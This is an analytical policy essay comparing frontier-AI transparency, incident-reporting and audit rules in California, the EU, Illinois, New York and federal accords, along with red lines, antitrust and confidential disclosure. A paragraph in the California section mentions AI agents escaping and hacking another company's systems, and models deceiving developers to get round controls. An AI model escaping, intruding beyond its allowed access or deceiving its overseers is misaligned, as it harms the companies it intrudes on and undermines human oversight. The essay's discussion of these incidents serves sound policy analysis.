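European officials receive more information than Californian ones, but the European public is entitled to less than the Californian public. Companies that sign the Code of Practice give the AI Office their whole framework and a full report on each model. They also give it an estimate of when they will reach the next risk tier, the kind of forecast that Anthropic had METR redact. The public gets summaries, and only to the extent that publishing them helps people assess or reduce the risk. Signing is optional, and Meta refused in July 2025, but the AI Act also binds companies that don't sign.

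### Gaps in coverage and redaction

The American line covers far fewer models than the European one. In May 2026, according to CSIS, Epoch AI estimated that three models were above 10^26 operations and about fifteen were between 10^25 and 10^26. These estimates may have been too high, since Anthropic later disclosed that most of its 2026 models fell below 10^26. A model below 10^26 isn't a frontier model under SB 53, so its developer may release it without the summary of test results that the law would otherwise require. Anthropic publishes system cards anyway, but a less open company could choose not to.

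The EU's AI Office can extend the rules to a smaller model that it considers dangerous, but California's officials can only suggest new definitions to the legislature, starting by January 2027. The California Department of Technology's *Transparency in Frontier AI Act* lists the definitions that the department must review. Under the law, the department must prefer definitions that outsiders can check. Training compute is a poor choice by that standard, since outsiders misjudged for months how much Anthropic had used.

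Under California's SB 53, a company that redacts a published document must describe what kind of information it removed and why, as far as it can without revealing that information. It must also keep the unredacted text for five years. These rules are useful, but the allowance for trade secrets could cover almost any detailed measurement of a model, and the law doesn't appoint anyone to check whether a redaction was necessary.

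Illinois comes closer to solving this problem. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* gives an auditor access to the unredacted versions of everything a large developer publishes, though the company may forbid copying and require the auditor to read the documents on its premises. The company then publishes a redacted version of the auditor's report and sends the state the same redacted copy. An auditor whom the company chooses and pays could therefore know more than the attorney general who enforces the law. The company can't tie the fee to the result, and neither side may have a financial interest in the other. The audit establishes only whether the company followed the law and its own framework, which could be weak, not whether its models are safe.

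New York may end up with the most detailed rules. Pozza, Scott and White explain in *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* that the state is giving a new office in its financial regulator the power to write regulations. That office could specify what a framework must contain, which California's law leaves open. Davis Polk, a law firm, notes that the office may also accept federal rules for reporting incidents in place of the state's own. But lawmakers cut the maximum fines from $10 million and $30 million to $1 million and $3 million, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. A fine of $1 million is 0.2% of the revenue of the smallest company with the main duties, and a far smaller share for the leading developers.

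### California's first year

*Trust but Verify*, a report for the Carnegie Endowment by Singer, Ziosi and colleagues (2026), presents SB 53 as a way of gathering evidence. Governments risk fixing bad rules in place if they regulate AI too early and leaving people unprotected if they wait. The law therefore relies on companies to design their own precautions and disclose the evidence for them, and it lets officials verify their claims. After a year, the report finds that verification needs work. It calls for stronger independent evaluation and for the government to receive enough information on serious incidents. It also says California still has to settle how much detail a framework should contain.

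The hack of Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents showed how little the incident rule covers. Most of the law's definition of a critical safety incident depends on death, injury or the realisation of a catastrophic risk. An AI agent that escapes and breaks into another company's computers usually causes none of these. Even without such harm, the definition covers a model that deceives its developer to get round its controls, if this makes a catastrophe materially more likely. According to Pho, Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 53, thinks the governor should have accepted an earlier, stricter bill.

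In November 2026 California proposed going further. *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) summarises recommendations that the state set minimum standards itself, require independent testing at every stage from training to release, and gain the power to shut down a model in an emergency. The state could also cap the use of AI to design its own successors. Part of the red line would then be public law, which a company could not rewrite. In June, CSIS had found that shutdown powers had lost support among legislators, so opinion seems to have moved quickly after the summer's incidents.

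*Regulating the Frontier* (2026), by John Bailey of the American Enterprise Institute, defends the existing approach. Bailey calls mandatory transparency the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can follow. This is a good argument against writing particular tests into a statute, but a weaker one against a duty to report every escape, since that duty doesn't depend on how the technology works.

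### Federal secrecy and the White House accord

The federal government has no comparable law. In June 2026, President Trump created a voluntary scheme under which companies let officials examine models before release. CSIS lists five companies with agreements for such tests: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI.

Protect Democracy's *Office of the National Cyber Director Complaint* (2026) asks a court to make the government release the rules it uses to decide who may use which models. The campaign group alleges that officials have built this system "almost entirely in secret", and that the Department of Commerce once gave a leading developer ninety minutes to comply with a directive. If the allegation is right, developers don't know the limits they are held to. This prevents them from deliberately stopping just short of those limits, but it also prevents them from preparing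 for them, and outsiders can't tell whether officials treat every company alike.

On 29 September 2026, Trump and the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed a two-page White House accord (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Under the accord, each company that trains frontier models should have internal controls, a separate internal team that checks them, an outside auditor, and a committee of independent directors who receive the reports and make sure the company fixes any problems. Trump called the accord morally binding, but it creates no legal duty or penalty.

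The accord sets no capability threshold and doesn't require companies to publish their auditors' findings. Directors receive the findings, but the public learns only that the companies have promised to inspect themselves. This could still improve safety, because a director who has read an alarming report may be liable for ignoring it, though it does nothing to reassure rivals.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei proposed making much of this compulsory. Frontier developers would have to assess risks, accept outside tests and let evaluators work inside their laboratories. The government could block dangerous training, and a company might have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Rivals would probably notice the wait, and a delay they can see is what reassures them most. The effect of having evaluators inside the laboratories would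 depend on what the law let them publish. METR, for example, couldn't publish most of the key evidence it saw at Anthropic.

Congress is also considering outside audits. DLA Piper (2026), a law firm, describes a bipartisan draft called the Great American AI Act, under which the federal government would license and oversee the organisations that audit large developers. Auditors who need a licence would have a reason to please the government as well as the company that pays them.

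### Why the call for red lines names no lines

The Global Call for AI Red Lines, launched at the UN General Assembly in September 2025, asked governments to agree on international limits by the end of 2026. Its signatories included 12 Nobel laureates, 10 former heads of state and ministers, and more than 300 other prominent people. It did not specify the level of AI capability at which any limit would apply. Governments had not reached an agreement on international limits by early December 2026.

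The organisers wanted governments and scientists to negotiate the details, partly because people who support limits disagree about where to set them. They also had reason to fear setting them in the wrong place. OpenAI hesitated to release GPT-2 in 2019, and if governments had banned anything much stronger in response, they would have outlawed GPT-3, which turned out to be fairly harmless.

Critics of such appeals say that vague wording attracts signatures but makes the appeals harder to enforce. Recent American experience supports them. California's governor vetoed Wiener's earlier bill, which required developers to be able to shut down their models, and signed a later one that mostly requires disclosure. Six competing companies agreed to the White House accord, which sets no red line. CSIS finds that the most burdensome state proposals failed, while those close to existing industry practice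 became law.

Governments agree to exact thresholds for things they can count. The state laws specify numbers of training operations, dollars and deaths, and EU members agreed on 10^25 training operations. Nobody can yet measure how close a model is to helping a terrorist, so AI red lines are vague because of poor measurement as well as diplomacy.

A vague agreement can also lead to a precise one. The Vienna Convention of 1985 committed countries to protect the ozone layer without requiring any cuts. Two years later, the Montreal Protocol added limits on particular chemicals, with dates for meeting them. That worked because the convention had set up regular meetings to negotiate such limits, and because factories could measure what they produced. The call for red lines set a deadline but could not create a body with the power to set the lines.

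Campaigners could instead start from limits that companies have already published. OpenAI's framework requires a halt if AI improves itself so quickly that a generation of progress takes a fifth of the time it took in 2024, and that pace lasts for several months. Anthropic's threshold is a doubling of the pace, but crossing it doesn't require a halt. A common red line based only on what both companies already accept would let them go well past the point that Anthropic declared it had reached in November.

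### The antitrust problem

American antitrust law makes it risky for companies to agree on a common limit. The law forbids competitors to make agreements that unreasonably restrict trade, and an agreement to delay or withhold products is a standard example. Even if the companies sign nothing, a court can infer an agreement from private meetings followed by similar behaviour, and good intentions are a poor defence.

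A company that announces its own limit in public takes a smaller risk, but still some, because it hasn't agreed to anything with another company. In 2006 the Federal Trade Commission accused Valassis, a publisher of newspaper coupons, of using a call with investors to invite its main rival to stop competing on price. A public promise to keep a safety limit if rivals do the same has a similar form. A regulator would probably judge a promise about safety more leniently than one about prices, but a plaintiff could still present it as an offer.

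Chatbot subscribers filed a lawsuit on 18 September arguing that AI company leaders' public support for a slowdown amounted to an illegal agreement (Associated Press, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*). To win, they would normally have to show more than that several executives expressed the same opinion within a few weeks. Even if the case fails, it could make companies more cautious about what they say.

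Amodei had asked the government for a narrow exemption that would let companies discuss safety, while Sam Altman had said that safety work did not need to wait for one. In *AI & Antitrust* (2026), the US Chamber of Commerce, a business group, asked antitrust experts about such an exemption. Most opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators about what companies may do. Guidance would be quicker to write than an exemption and easier to withdraw. It would not bind private plaintiffs like the subscribers, although a court might take it into account.

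The White House accord, in which the companies agreed to meet regularly and set safety standards, doesn't solve the problem either. In a 1940 case about oil prices, the Supreme Court held that informal encouragement from officials doesn't excuse an illegal agreement. Companies are much safer if they jointly ask for a law and then each obey it, because the courts protect petitions to the government. This is a practical reason for a legislature or regulator to set a common line, besides the difficulty of trusting rivals to keep to a private one.

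### The cryptography announcement

On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI showed how companies can tell the public about a dangerous finding without releasing all the details. Their *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* (2026) announced that unreleased models had found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies had told the US government first. They named no algorithms and withheld their methods, but said that there was no immediate threat to the public and that the newer American standards, designed to resist quantum computers, were unaffected. Both said they would move to those standards in the first half of 2027.

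The public therefore got the general result and the response, while the government got enough detail to act. Defenders learned to switch to the new standards without attackers learning how to break the old ones. The public also had more than the companies' word to rely on. The Record's *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat* (2026) reported that British officials, briefed by the Americans, confirmed that the discovery was real and concerned algorithms now in use.

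The government had already revealed some of the news on 2 December, three days before the statement, when the National Security Agency urged the most sensitive American networks to "immediately accelerate" their move to the new standards. Withholding the names of the algorithms also left people to guess which systems were at risk. Bloomingbit's *FT Says OpenAI, Anthropic AI Research Did Not Break RSA-2048* (2026) described a sharp fall in the price of Bitcoin, alongside a report that one of the most widely used standards was safe. If that report is right, saying so in the official statement might have prevented some of the alarm.

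Layered disclosure suits cryptography better than it suits most AI dangers, because a safe replacement already existed and everyone could start adopting it. People warned that a model could soon help build a new pathogen would have no such remedy. Other laboratories also learned from the announcement that these weaknesses exist and that AI can find them, which may be the most useful hint it gave them.

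### Confidential disclosure and its critics

Regulators can use information that would be dangerous for a rival developer to have. The Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* argues that reporting duties protect regulators from "unknown unknowns", or dangerous models they know nothing about. In theory, a confidential report also avoids the race that public news might start. A regulator with reports from every leading developer can compare them. Anthropic's promise to match its competitors' safety depends on evidence that all of them have contained the risk, and a regulator could supply that evidence in one sentence without revealing anyone's safeguards.

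These benefits depend on the regulator being able to act. California's Office of Emergency Services can pass incident reports to the legislature, the governor or the federal government, but SB 53 gives it no power to stop a model. Until the state adopts something like the November recommendations, an alarming report on an internal model might not lead to any intervention.

One objection to reporting only to regulators is that a regulator may come to serve the industry it oversees, which is known as capture. Winshell (2025), in *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line*, reported that lobbying by technology companies weakened SB 53. CSIS records that legislators added compulsory outside evaluation to the bill in July 2025 and later removed it. This happened in a public process, and private pressure on a regulator would be harder to see. The experts are also few and move between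 jobs. Of the people who worked on the Carnegie report, one writer has since joined Anthropic, another now works for the Californian office that receives the confidential reports, and an adviser has joined OpenAI. None of this is improper, but an official may hesitate to offend a likely future employer.

Axios' *AI leaders beg* (2026) reports that David Sacks called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", a term that usually implies that large companies want rules their smaller rivals can't afford to follow. Confidential rules would make that suspicion harder to refute.

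Leaks are another danger, because each extra copy of a secret can be stolen. In 2016, hackers broke into the US securities regulator's filing system and traded on companies' unpublished results. California limits its reports on internal models to staff who need to see them, and it asks only for summaries. Summaries reduce the damage a thief could do, but they also give regulators less information. A leaked reading could be worse than a published one, since rivals would learn of the danger without any explanation or plan.

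Secrecy also removes public pressure on the company and the regulator. If officials receive a troubling report and do nothing, voters can't object. California will publish anonymous totals of the incidents it has reviewed, with the first report due in January 2027, but these won't show which companies were involved. Employees are a partial safeguard, because laws in California and Illinois protect certain safety staff who report serious dangers. California keeps those reports confidential too, however. New York's legislators removed such protections from the RAISE Act, according to CSIS.

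Most of these objections weaken if the secrecy has an end date. SB 53 makes companies keep redacted passages on file for five years, but it never requires them to publish those passages. In contrast, the Federal Reserve names its emergency borrowers after two years. A measurement of an unreleased model loses most of its value to rivals much sooner than two years, often once the company has released a better model.
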